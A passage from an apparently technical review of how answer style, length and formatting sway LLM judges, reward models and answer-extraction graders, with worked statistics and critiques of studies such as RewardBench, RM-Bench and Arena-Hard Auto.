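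The preference also depended on the topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown every time for math questions (+1.00), but scored +0.25 and 0.00 for creative writing, where GPT-4o preferred plain prose (−0.45). Each score is based on only ten pairs, shown in both orders, but the pattern makes sense because a list of steps suits a calculation better than a story.

#### Why a large score can have a small effect

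A style score of +0.76 measures how often the judge prefers markdown when nothing else differs, but not how much quality it would give up for markdown. Suppose a judge rates an answer by its quality plus a bonus of 0.1 for markdown. Markdown then wins every comparison between two versions of equal quality. But if the difference in quality between two models' answers varies with a standard deviation of 1, the same bonus raises markdown's win rate from 50% to only 54%.

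Comparing answers with identical content is therefore a very good way to detect a style preference, but it gives a poor estimate of how much that preference affects a leaderboard. To measure that, an experimenter needs to take one model's answer in two styles, compare each version with the same answer from an opposing model, and see how often the verdict changes.

### Style changes in research ideas

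Ji and colleagues used graded scores instead of forced choices in SciStyleBench, their benchmark of rewritten research ideas. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the variants, and the judges scored each one on novelty, feasibility, significance, rigor and clarity. To control for the tidying that comes with rewriting, they used a single plain paraphrase rather than a second rewrite.

The 0.566-point average shift mentioned earlier ignores direction, so random variation alone could produce a figure that large. If style had no effect on a judge's scores but they varied at random with a standard deviation of half a point, the expected absolute difference between two scores would be 0.564. Ji and colleagues could distinguish an effect of style from random variation by reporting the average signed shift for each style, in which random variation would mostly cancel out.

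Clarity scores moved by 1.185 points, more than those for any other criterion. But clarity depends partly on presentation, so a judge should change that score when hype makes an idea harder to understand. If the 1.185 comes from the same scores as the 0.566, scores for the other four criteria moved by an average of about 0.41 points. A shift in the rigor score is better evidence of bias, because making an idea sound more confident doesn't make its method any sounder.

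To test whether the judges responded to content at all, the researchers compared versions with stronger and weaker substance. The judges scored the stronger version higher in 50.4% of comparisons, and in 55.4% when the stronger version was plain and the weaker one had persuasive packaging. A tie counts as a failure, so these rates aren't equivalent to coin flips. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, succeeded only 2% of the time without background literature, almost certainly because it gave most versions the same score.

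The style changes also affected which ideas would be selected. When the researchers ranked all 600 ideas in a new style, 15.9% of the top 30 (about five ideas) and 4.6% of the top five changed. A neutral paraphrase would probably cause some of this turnover too, since small random changes can move an idea across the cutoff.

Telling the judges to think about style before scoring did not help, and the average shift was still 0.581 points. A separate model trained to describe each idea's style to the judge reduced the average shift only to 0.501 points, but it raised the judge's success rate against persuasive packaging from 55.4% to 89.9%. A judge can evidently get much better at recognizing substance while its scores remain almost as sensitive to wording.

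### A study that found almost no length bias

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, report a result that seems to contradict the rewrite experiments. They tested 21 judges on 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, and the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. The judges included all five of Soumik's and newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

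Llama 3.3 70B preferred longer versions most strongly in Soumik's experiment (+0.44), but its correlation in Norman and colleagues' data was only 0.0011. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored shorter versions in the experiment but had the highest correlation of the five models, at 0.0035.

Both results could be correct. Soumik measured how judges respond when someone edits an answer, while a correlation across ordinary pairs also reflects every other difference between long and short answers. Suppose a judge adds 0.3 points for each unit of length, but the longer answers in a benchmark come from rambling models and are otherwise 0.3 points worse per unit. The correlation between length and score would then be zero, although padding any answer by one unit would still raise its score by 0.3 points.

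Length can also correlate positively with winning when the judge ignores length. In the earlier tutoring example, longer answers won because they contained an extra correct step, and padding would have gained nothing. Norman and colleagues' result therefore can't show that judges no longer reward padding, and they caution against applying it beyond the instructions and measure they used.

But such small correlations are surprising even for ordinary pairs. Anand's judges graded responses to a set of prompts that included MT-Bench's, and among responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score was 0.21 to 0.25. Those responses came from newer models, which could explain some of the difference.

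The human votes provide another check, because Norman and colleagues' judges agreed with them 79–85% of the time, excluding ties. If the human votes had a correlation of 0.20 with length, a judge that agreed with them 84% of the time, and whose disagreements were unrelated to length, would have a correlation of 0.14. For that correlation to be close to zero, the judge's disagreements would have to favor short answers by just the right amount, and 21 judges are unlikely to do this independently. The paper doesn't report the correlation for the human votes, so they may not track length either.

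Another possible explanation is how the researchers recorded verdicts after swapping the answers. Suppose answer A is 100 words longer than answer B, and the judge picks A in both orders. The verdict is "first answer" when A comes first and "second answer" when it comes second. If the analysis records these positions but leaves the length difference at +100 both times, one row links extra length to a win and the other to a loss. The two rows cancel, so any consistent judge would have a correlation near zero, however strongly it favored long answers.

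Norman and colleagues state that they ran both orders, but not how they coded the verdicts from the swapped one. With 2,391 pairs, sampling error alone would typically move a correlation by about 0.02, yet all 21 correlations lie between 0 and 0.011. This is a slight hint that the verdicts from the two orders cancelled out, but it isn't conclusive because the judges saw the same pairs and their errors are related. The researchers plan to release every verdict along with the order of the answers, which would show whether cancellation occurred. Until then, the result is weak evidence that length no longer matters.

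### Dividing a gap between two groups

The experiments so far estimate how much a chosen edit changes a score. Style's share also depends on how much the styles that people or models actually use contribute to the differences in their scores. Kunievsky and Pertusi found a way to estimate this with rewrites. On essays scored from 1 to 6, American students from wealthier backgrounds scored 0.67 points higher than students from poorer backgrounds, and the researchers wanted to know how much of this gap was due to style.

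They started from the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which social scientists often use to study wage gaps. Suppose the wealthier group averages 3.6 and the poorer group 3.0, and that the poorer group's essays would average 3.1 under the scoring rule applied to the wealthier group. Then

3.6 − 3.0 = (3.6 − 3.1) + (3.1 − 3.0)

The first bracket is the part of the gap due to differences between the essays, and the second is the part due to differences in scoring. The equation is always true because it adds and subtracts the same 3.1.

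Rewrites make it possible to split the first bracket into content and style. GPT-4o rewrote each essay at six levels of writing quality, from clumsy to polished, with instructions to keep the arguments the same. Kunievsky and Pertusi call the result a "generated panel". Every essay now exists in the same six styles, so the difference between the groups' average scores over these rewrites reflects content. The style part is the rest of the first bracket:

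style gap = (original − rewrite average) for wealthier students − (original − rewrite average) for poorer students

| Part of the gap | Points | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content | 0.456 | 69% |
| Style | 0.173 | 26% |
| Scoring rules | 0.034 | 5% |
| Total | 0.663 | 100% |

This is a share of the gap between two averages, not of the variance among essays. The rewrites vary style within the same essay, so the method also avoids much of the overlap that meant style's share could be anywhere from 10% to 75% in these researchers' regressions.

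However, no person scored the rewrites. The researchers trained a model on the human scores of the original essays, separately for each group, and used it to predict the rewrites' scores. Its predictions explained about 75% of the variance in the original essays' scores. The 26% figure depends on the predictions for the rewrites, which may be less accurate because GPT-4o's prose is unlike most student writing.

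#### Whether content and style add

The method assumes that the score is the sum of a content part and a style part, and that a given rewrite adds the same amount to both groups' scores on average. This assumption would fail if polished prose helped strong arguments more than weak ones. Suppose the two groups' essays differ by 0.4 points when everyone writes clumsily and by 0.8 when everyone writes well. Then the content gap has no single value, and the estimate depends on which styles the researchers included.

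Kunievsky and Pertusi checked this by comparing how much each group gained from moving between quality levels. The gains ranged from several tenths of a point to well over one point, and the two groups' gains differed by about a tenth as much. This supports the assumption for the group averages, at least as measured by the scoring model. Within each group, polish could still help some kinds of essay more than others.

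Another version of the calculation doesn't need the assumption. GPT-4o rewrote every essay in its default style, and 76% of the gap remained, with 19% due to style and 5% due to scoring rules. The 76% is the share of the gap that would be left if every student had GPT-4o rewrite their essay before handing it in. Without the assumption, though, the result applies only to that one style.

Style's share of the gap also varied by essay topic. When the researchers analyzed each topic separately, it ranged from 26% to 46%, so it was higher for nearly every topic than the 26% for all the essays together. This is probably because the two groups weren't spread evenly over the topics. If wealthier students more often wrote on topics that got high scores, pooling the essays would widen the gap without adding much to the part due to style.

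### If the groups were two language models

The same method could divide the gap between two models on a leaderboard, and it would be simpler in some ways. Both models answer the same prompts, so an uneven spread of topics can't distort the result. If the same judge scores all the answers by the same rule, the scoring term disappears. The judge can also score the rewrites directly, so the method doesn't need a model that predicts scores.

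Suppose model A averages 8.0 and model B 7.0. A rewriter puts all their answers into the same set of styles, and the averages become 7.4 for A and 6.8 for B. The content gap is 7.4 − 6.8 = 0.6. The style gap is (8.0 − 7.4) − (7.0 − 6.8) = 0.4, so style accounts for 40% of A's one-point lead.

But a capable rewriter may also correct mistakes, and the weaker model makes more of them. If these corrections raise B's rewritten average from 6.8 to 7.1, the content gap shrinks to 0.3 and the style gap grows to 0.7. Style's share rises from 40% to 70%, although neither model's original answers have changed. A second rewrite wouldn't fix this, because the corrections would already be in the first one. This problem is probably worse for language models than for students' persuasive essays, since many benchmark answers contain facts or calculations that a rewriter can easily correct.

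The choice of rewriter could also favor one side. If GPT-4o rewrote its own answers and a competitor's, its own would probably change less. This would matter if traces of the competitor's original style survived the rewrite and were counted as content. Repeating the analysis with another company's rewriter would show whether the result depends on the choice of rewriter.

For a leaderboard based on pairwise votes, the analyst would have to use Bradley–Terry strengths instead of average scores. The effects of content and style would then have to add on the scale of strengths, not win rates. Voters would also need to compare the rewritten answers, which takes far more effort than asking an LLM judge. In either case, a fairly easy safeguard is to plant known errors in some answers before rewriting them and count how many the rewriter fixes.

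## Predicting verdicts from style alone and from stated criteria

Rewrite experiments require new text, new verdicts and a check that each rewrite kept the original content. Two other audits take less work because they need no rewrites. One trains a program to predict existing verdicts without understanding the responses, then counts how many it gets right. The other has a judge score criteria such as correctness and style separately, then tests whether the judge's overall verdict follows from those scores.

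### Guessing labels from surface features

Researchers check LLM judges and reward models against label sets, which are collections of responses with a record of which ones are better. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) has 2,985 prompts, each with a "chosen" and a "rejected" response. A reward model gets a point each time it scores the chosen response higher. A high total is only weak evidence that the model recognizes good answers if a rule that ignores the content would do nearly as well.

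To test how well such a rule works, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, trained three simple predictors on several public label sets. One uses only the number of words. Another uses ten counts and rates, such as line breaks, digits, capital letters and hedging words like "might". The third uses up to 20,000 short runs of characters. The researchers fixed the features and settings in advance so that the results wouldn't partly reflect how much effort went into tuning. For each label set, they report the result of the best predictor.

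Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this style-only predictor picks up some content through its character runs. For example, a run of five characters can spell "sorry", which often identifies a refusal, and refusing is a matter of content.

The first of two safeguards against inflated results is group-aware folds. The researchers split the data into five parts, keeping all items from the same source together, then train on four parts and predict the labels in the fifth. If they split the items at random, a predictor could get labels right by matching a topic or phrase to the answer that won in the training data.

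The other safeguard is a permutation test, which shuffles the labels and retrains the predictors. Shuffled labels have no real connection to the responses, so accuracy should fall to chance, and higher accuracy would indicate a mistake in the procedure. Accuracy with shuffled labels stayed within about 1.3 percentage points of chance.

Accuracy also depends on whether the predictor receives one response or two. Suppose the longer answer always wins, with lengths of 50 and 100 words on one prompt and 500 and 1,000 on another. No length cutoff separates winners from losers, because a 100-word answer wins and a 500-word answer loses, so a predictor that receives one answer at a time will make mistakes. If it receives both answers, it can pick the longer one and be right every time. Judges on these benchmarks usually choose between two responses, so the paired result is the relevant one. The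 responses are in random order, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Label set | Source of the labels | Pairs | Accuracy of style-only predictor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 2,575 | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | How the pair was built | 2,985 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | How the pair was built | 5,926 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | How the pair was built | 3,981 | 54.7% |

All four results are above chance, but none is close to the 99.6% accuracy that the same predictors reached on a dataset from an overlapping group of researchers. In that dataset, the label follows directly from how a program generated each text.

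Some of what the predictors learned was probably specific to each label set. Chen and colleagues could test a predictor trained on one set on another in only two cases, because most of the sets use incompatible labels. Accuracy was equivalent to roughly 58% and 55%. If people and benchmark builders all favored the same style, the predictors should have transferred better.

The paired figures for RewardBench and RM-Bench are also lower than they should be. When the predictors received one RM-Bench response at a time, they reached a kappa of 0.221. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and with equal numbers of chosen and rejected responses, 0.221 means that they classified 61% correctly. A paired rule could classify both responses this way, pick the one labeled "chosen" and flip a coin if both get the same label. On average, it would be right exactly as often as the single-response predictor.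 A style-only rule can therefore reach at least 61% on RM-Bench and, by the same argument, at least 65% on RewardBench.

Chen and colleagues also exaggerate how much the MT-Bench result changes when responses are compared in pairs, because they mix units. They contrast a kappa of 0.30 for single responses with an accuracy of 67.4% for pairs. The kappa is 0.300 for single responses and 0.348 for pairs.

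### Why 67.4% accuracy isn't a 67% style share

Guessing already gives 50%, so the style-only predictor gains only 17.4 points on MT-Bench. Accuracy also isn't measured in units of variance. If the strength of voters' preferences and the predictor's scores both follow a bell curve, the two are related by

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation between the predictor's score and the preference. An accuracy of 67.4% gives r = 0.52, so the predictor would explain r², or 27%, of the variance in preferences. For 62.4% the figure is 14%, and for 54.7% it is 2%.

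The 27% applies to individual votes, not model averages, and it includes the effects of anything correlated with style. For example, the length rule would be just as accurate if voters cared only about correctness and the correct answer happened to be longer in 67.4% of pairs. The figure can also be too low, because voters may prefer longer answers on some kinds of prompts and shorter ones on others, and these preferences cancel out in a single length rule.

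The accuracy is more useful as a baseline for judges. Chen and colleagues propose subtracting it from the rate at which people agree with the labels, and call the difference validation power. Norman and colleagues' judges agreed with MT-Bench's human votes 79–85% of the time, excluding ties. A judge that agrees 82% of the time therefore does about 15 points better than a predictor that uses only style, and 32 points better than chance. The judge may have reached the remaining verdicts from the answers' content, so the comparison doesn't show that it relied on style for them.

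Human votes were the easiest labels to predict, which is surprising because Chen and colleagues expected labels to be easier to predict when they come from the way a pair was built. They suggest that either their theory is incomplete or people's preferences on MT-Bench are largely about length, but their data aren't enough to tell which. If the votes do follow length, the near-zero length correlations that Norman and colleagues report for judges are even harder to explain.

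### How RewardBench reversed the length cue

Because reward models tend to favor long responses, Lambert and colleagues designed RewardBench so that chosen responses would be about as long as rejected ones, or shorter. A model that simply picks the longer response should then do badly.

Chen and colleagues found that the chosen response is longer in only 40.3% of pairs, so always picking the shorter one would be right 59.7% of the time, if pairs of equal length count as successes.

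Because of this cue, two reward models that are equally good at recognizing the better response can get different scores. Suppose both recognize it in half of the pairs, whatever the lengths. In the other half, one model picks the shorter response and the other picks the longer. The first scores 50% + 0.5 × 59.7%, or about 80%, and the second about 70%.

RewardBench checked length by comparing the averages for chosen and rejected responses within each subset, but length can still predict which response was chosen when the averages are equal. Suppose four chosen responses have 100, 100, 100 and 500 words, and the four rejected ones have 200 each. Both groups average 200 words, but the chosen response is shorter in three of the four pairs.

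Response length is partly a legitimate cue. In 490 of RewardBench's safety pairs, the chosen response is a refusal, which suits a dangerous request and is usually short. In another 250, the request only sounds dangerous and the refusal is the wrong answer. If refusals are always shorter, picking the shorter response is right in 490 of these 740 pairs. To reach 59.7% overall, it must also be right in 57.5% of the other 2,245 pairs, so refusals explain only a small part of the cue.

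RewardBench answers also differ in surface features other than length. In 447 pairs, one answer is a person's solution to a math problem and the other is a language model's faulty solution. A predictor that can tell human writing from model writing would get these pairs right without checking any math. Lambert and colleagues warn that formats in the reasoning section may contain accidental cues of this kind.

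Chen and colleagues conclude that the length rule reversed the cue's direction without changing its size. The cue clearly favors short responses, but they did not measure RewardBench without the rule, so their claim about the cue's size is a guess.

In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on long pieces of writing, short responses are more common among the rejected ones. A preference for longer responses, which lowers a reward model's score on RewardBench, could therefore raise its score on this benchmark.

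### How RM-Bench balances style

*RM-Bench* (2024) builds style differences into the test instead of trying to remove them. Every correct and incorrect response exists in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with markdown. A reward model can then face every combination. With only the first two styles, the comparisons look like this:

| Correct response | Incorrect response | Result of picking the longer one |
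| --- | --- | --- |
| Concise | Concise | About 50% right |
| Detailed | Concise | Right |
| Concise | Detailed | Wrong |
| Detailed | Detailed | About 50% right |

A preference for length gains as much in the second row as it loses in the third. A preference for brevity also gains in one row what it loses in the other, so neither raises the overall score. The separate rows also show how much a reward model depends on style. If it is right 95% of the time in the second row and 40% in the third, style often overrides its judgment of content.

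The 54.7% figure may not come from this balancing, however. According to *RM-R1* (2025), a paper on training reward models, RM-Bench has 1,327 samples. Three styles on each side give nine comparisons per sample, or 11,943 in total. Chen and colleagues used 3,981, or three per sample, so they probably compared only responses in the same style. Matching styles also weakens style cues, but it doesn't test what happens when those cues favor the wrong response.

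Crossing styles can't remove every surface cue either. The single-response result implies a predictor can reach 61% on these pairs, so the correct and incorrect versions must still differ in ways a simple program can detect. In the safety section, for example, the difference could be in how refusals are worded.

RM-Bench also tested whether a reward model's score predicts its effect on the language models trained with it. The paper measured how often each reward model preferred a concise correct answer to a wordy incorrect one, and compared the results with the AlpacaEval scores of the corresponding language models. Language models whose reward models did better on this test gained more from AlpacaEval's length control.

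The developers interpret this as evidence that reward models that recognize substance train models with less length bias. But a reward model that always picks the shorter answer would get a perfect score on those comparisons, and it would also train terse models, whose scores rise under length control. To rule this out, the developers would also need results from the comparisons in which the correct answer is the longer one.

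### The hidden weights of stated criteria

The other audit, which Feuer and colleagues introduced in *Style Outweighs Substance*, starts from the judge's instructions. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts on which an LLM judge compares each model's answer with a baseline answer. They told the judge to rate five criteria before giving an overall verdict, but didn't specify how much each should count. Then they correlated models' scores on each criterion with the models' overall scores, averaging over four judges.

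| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
| --- | --- |
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

They concluded that judges apply hidden weights, relying on style and completeness and nearly ignoring conciseness. The claim about conciseness is convincing, because a criterion with a substantial weight of its own should show a clearer correlation. But a correlation of 0.999 doesn't mean that style determines the verdict. The squared correlations, read as shares of variance, add up to 324% across the five criteria, because the criteria overlap so much that each can account for the same differences between models.

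Changing the answers gives better evidence about the weights. The researchers altered all the answers of the highest-scoring model in one way at a time and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. A sarcastic tone lowered the model's score by 96%, and compressing the answers as far as possible lowered it by 63%. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered it by only 13%, and making the vocabulary repetitive lowered it by 8%.

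These numbers show that the judge penalized factual errors surprisingly little, but they don't measure how it weighs style against truth, because the sarcastic version changed the tone of the whole answer and the false version changed only one fact. The sarcastic version also followed instructions to use an "obnoxious and irritating tone", which few people would want from an assistant. The penalty for compression is more revealing, because conciseness was one of the five stated criteria.

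### Testing whether the verdict follows from the criteria

A regression can use all the criteria at once. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, fitted this one to individual verdicts on Arena-Hard Auto:

overall = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + error

The program estimates each weight b. A second version adds squares and products of the criteria, so that style could, for example, count for more when both answers are correct. The table uses the better-fitting version. R² is the fraction of the variance in overall verdicts that the formula explains, and the rest is the unexplained variance.

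| Judge | Unexplained variance |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

When DeepSeek-R1-32B judged without reasoning, its scores on the stated criteria barely predicted its overall verdict. The judges tested are small or old by now, so the percentages probably don't apply to current ones.

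The unexplained variance doesn't measure the effect of style. Style was one of the five criteria, so if a judge based every verdict entirely on its style score, the unexplained variance would be zero. If a judge had a hidden preference for bold type that raised both its completeness score and its overall verdict, the formula would count that effect as explained too.

Even the criterion called style doesn't match response style. The judge's instructions define it partly as varied vocabulary and creativity, and they discourage long lists and generic introductions. A heavily formatted answer could therefore lose points for style. Other criteria also involve presentation, since the instructions include the statement that "short answers typically score higher on correctness".

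#### What the unexplained variance may contain

Some of the unexplained variance may arise because the judge followed its instructions. It had to consider how much each criterion should matter for each task, but the regression uses the same weights for every prompt. Suppose the correctness and style scores are unrelated, and a judge considers only correctness on half of the prompts and only style on the other half. Every verdict follows exactly from a stated criterion, but the best single formula gives each criterion a weight of 0.5 and explains only 50% of the variance.

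Unreadable output may also have weakened the fit in cases where the judge's overall verdict was readable but a criterion score wasn't. When a program couldn't find a score in the judge's response, the researchers recorded "no preference". This happened to about 13–17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's criterion scores on the sets of models for which it judged without reasoning, but to only 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's.

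Randomness in the verdicts may also contribute to the unexplained part. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) ran GPT-4.1 three times on the same 500 pairs of answers from a newer version of Arena-Hard, with identical instructions and the setting that minimizes randomness. On average, 21.2% of the results (a win for either model or a tie) changed between two runs. But in Feuer and colleagues' design, the judge gives its criterion scores and verdict in the same response. If it misreads an answer, both may shift, in which case only randomness in the final step adds to the unexplained part.

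Yorke also tested stated criteria more directly by changing them. New instructions made accuracy the main criterion, even when another response was more helpful. Results changed on 26.9% of prompts, only 6.7 percentage points more than rerunning both sets of instructions unchanged would produce. The average score fell by 0.49 points, which is within the margin of error.

The judge may not have applied the new priority, or most verdicts may already have been based on accuracy, since all the prompts were about coding or mathematics. A version that asked for a verdict with no reasoning, and also dropped other instructions, had a much larger effect. It changed results on 41.6% of prompts, mostly because the judge declared more ties.

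#### Why the criteria look interchangeable

Feuer and colleagues found that most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. If scores for correctness, completeness and style always rise and fall together, we can't use the regression to identify which of them determines the verdict.

A judge may form one overall impression and adjust every score to match it, which psychologists call a halo effect. But if the correlations are calculated from models' average scores, as seems likely, the choice of models could also produce them. The set includes both GPT-4 and OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022. An extremely weak model will do badly on correctness, completeness and style, which raises the correlations even if the judge scores each criterion independently. Repeating the analysis on closely matched models would help separate the two explanations.

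#### Why aggregation gives an R² of 0.998

Arena-Hard Auto uses a Bradley–Terry fit to combine its verdicts into one score per model, which Feuer and colleagues call an Elo score. When they used the criteria to predict these scores, R² rose to 0.998. They argue that combining the verdicts hides the uncertainty in them.

Averaging alone could produce such a jump, because it shrinks random differences between prompts but not consistent differences between models. If the criteria explained 10% of the variance in single verdicts, all of it from differences between models, and the rest were random, they would explain 98% of the variance in averages over 500 prompts.

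The small number of models also inflates R². Each set in the study has only ten to twelve models, so even five columns of random numbers would, on average, explain at least 45% of the variance. The version with squares and products has 20 terms, more than the number of models, so its R² had to be 1.000.

Feuer and colleagues are therefore right that a stable ranking doesn't mean the individual verdicts are reliable. But it isn't deceptive for random errors to cancel in an average. Between Yorke's first two runs, 105 results changed, 56 in favor of one model and 49 in favor of the other, and the average score moved by about a point. A consistent preference for one model's formatting wouldn't cancel.

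A model's rank can be uncertain even when its score is stable. The three identical runs would have placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models, because several other models had nearly the same score.

### When a criterion measures length

Both versions of the criteria audit assume that a score for a named criterion measures what its name suggests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) provides a useful check on this assumption, using verbosity ratings of models' responses from three LLM judges and 151 people. The study defines verbosity as unrequested additions, such as disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help, so a long answer isn't necessarily verbose.

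Across the 25 models, the judges' average verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. This suggests the judges largely treated verbosity as length, while people responded to something else.

But much of the difference may come from noise in the human ratings. People rated only 300 of the 2,500 responses, and the reliability of their model averages was 0.31. Random error of that size shrinks any correlation by a factor of √0.31, or 0.56. Correcting for it raises the human correlation from 0.44 to about 0.79, which isn't far from the judges' 0.87. The judges' ratings clearly followed length, but Contreras had too few human ratings to show that people's ratings followed it much less.

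### Inferring quality from several judges

Averaging several judges cancels their individual errors but not the errors they share. CARE, a method first described in 2025 in *From Many Voices to One*, tries to separate shared errors from quality using only the judges' scores. In the full version, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, treat each score as roughly

score = a × quality + b × hidden factor + noise

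where a and b differ between judges. The hidden factor could be length, tone or anything else that influences several judges at once, and there can be more than one.

The main version of the method first measures how each pair of judges' scores move together when the other judges' scores stay fixed. It then separates these relationships into a few direct links between particular judges and a few hidden factors that affect many of them. It treats the strongest hidden factor as quality and gives more weight to judges whose scores depend strongly on it.

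The method is not given response length, so researchers can check afterward whether a hidden factor correlates with it. For a set of peer reviews, one factor had a correlation of 0.49 with length. In a dataset on response safety, the correlation was only 0.12, so length explains very little of that factor.

Zhao and colleagues report that CARE reduced error, measured against existing labels, by up to 26.8% compared with a majority vote. On the same data, the reduction was 9% compared with a plain average of the same judges. After GPT-4 added emojis or superficial formatting to responses, CARE's combined scores shifted by an average of 0.375 points on a 10-point scale, about three-quarters of the 0.506-point shift in the plain average.

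These results depend on strong assumptions. If the judges agree more about length than about quality, the strongest shared factor will be length, and CARE will treat it as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the right factor, which works only if those ratings aren't also biased toward length.

The main version's exact guarantee also requires that, when each judge's weight on quality is multiplied by its weight on the hidden factor, the products add up to zero across judges. If the hidden factor is length and every judge rewards both quality and length, all the products are positive and can't add up to zero. Small departures from the condition cause only small errors, but a length preference shared by all judges could be a large departure.

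The main version assumes that quality and the hidden factors are independent. If better models also write longer answers, we can't tell from the judges' scores alone how much of the shared variation comes from quality and how much from length.

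## Formatting effects in tests with a known right answer

Response style also affects scores on tests with an answer key, because the way a model writes its answer can determine whether the scoring program finds it.

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. When asked for a runner's average speed, the open model Qwen2.5-7B ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After further training on math problems, the model ended with `\boxed{B}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around the answer. Both responses are right, but a program that reads only boxed answers marks the first one wrong.

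### How a program finds the answer

In answer extraction, a program picks the final answer out of a response. A strict extractor accepts only one format, such as a boxed answer, while a lenient one also accepts others, such as a letter after "the answer is" or the last number in the text. The program then compares the extracted answer with the key, and it may require identical text or also accept equivalent answers.

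The math test on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open models, required every response to end with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists correct answers that failed at each step of grading. The grading program found no answer in a response that ended "So it's 1/9". It couldn't convert "100%" into a number because of the percent sign. It also treated 0.333333 and 1/3 as different when comparing them.

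Lenient matching causes the opposite error. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. The first scoring rule, meant to allow for differences in form, counted a response as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it. Under a strict rule, the system's score on one test fell from 48.9 to 19.2, while the scores of simpler systems changed by only a few points. The system had learned from labels made with the same lenient rule, which rewarded length, and 435 of the answers it had counted as correct were longer than six words, compared with 32 for a plain baseline.

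### Readable answers and correct answers

If unreadable answers count as wrong, then

accuracy = share of answers that are readable × share of readable answers that are correct

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, use this formula and point out that it describes a score without explaining what caused it. Suppose two models take the same test:

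| Model | Readable | Correct when readable | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 95% | 70% | 66.5% |
| B | 70% | 80% | 56.0% |

A leads by 10.5 points, although B is right more often when the program can read its answer. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the lead splits into two parts:

ln(66.5/56) = ln(95/70) + ln(70/80)

The left side is 0.172, which is the sum of +0.305 from format and −0.134 from content, with a small difference due to rounding. In percentage points, the Shapley rule gives +18.75 for format and −8.25 for content.

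*Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (2026) describes a benchmark that gives unreadable outputs a score of zero. On one task, Emotion-LLaMA averaged 5.22 and AffectGPT 4.64, but the scoring program could read 61% of Emotion-LLaMA's outputs and only 17% of AffectGPT's. On readable outputs alone, Emotion-LLaMA averaged 8.61 and AffectGPT 27.38. This doesn't establish that AffectGPT is three times as good, because its readable outputs may have come from the easiest items.

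### Why unreadable answers may be harder

Model B's 80% covers only the answers the program could read. On a hard problem, a model may keep writing until it reaches the length limit and never state an answer. Some problems also have answers that are awkward to write, such as matrices. B might do much worse than 80% on the problems where the program couldn't read its answer.

If both models' unreadable answers are right with the same probability x, A's true accuracy is 66.5 + 5x percent and B's is 56 + 30x percent. These are equal when x is 0.42, so B is the better model if more than 42% of the unreadable answers are right, and A is better if fewer are.

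Finding out requires marking the unreadable answers again, by hand or with a better program. Lyu used LLMs to read 2,720 responses to multiple-choice questions, without giving them the answer key or the name of the model that wrote each response. Lyu's extractor, which accepts boxed answers and several other explicit forms, had already processed the same responses. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

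| Responses | Correct, before training | Correct, after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extractor found an answer | 64% | 63% |
| Extractor found none | 39% | 52% |
| Extractor found none, but the LLM readers did | 59% | 69% |

Unreadable responses were right less often, mostly because a quarter to a third of them contained no answer that the LLM readers could find either. Those that did state an answer were right about as often as the readable responses.

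The readable share falls both when a model states its answer in an unexpected place and when it never reaches an answer, but only the first is a matter of style. In one of Lyu's pilot tests, training raised the readable share from 54.8% to 75.8%, while accuracy among readable answers rose only from 55.8% to 56.7%. The formula assigns about 95% of the resulting gain in score (on the log scale) to readability, but Lyu attributes most of the gain to the model stating an answer at all.

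Leaving unreadable answers out of the total doesn't solve the problem, because it assumes that the questions were of average difficulty and lets a model gain by skipping hard ones. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) asked models to sort 38,377 documents into sixteen categories. The scoring program couldn't read 9 of gpt-oss-20b's replies and 2,771 of Mistral 7B's. Leaving those replies out raised Mistral's accuracy by about three points, but the researchers would need to read them to know whether the model deserved the increase.

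#### Using a language model to match answers

A language model can do this reading cheaply if it is given the correct answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this answer matching. The tested model answers in its own words, and a second model decides whether the response means the same as the reference answer.

One study measured how well several graders agreed with a rule-based checker on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition math problems. On its scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 when it checked answers against the reference answer. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, scored 0.98 on the same task but 0.72 when it had to judge answers without the reference.

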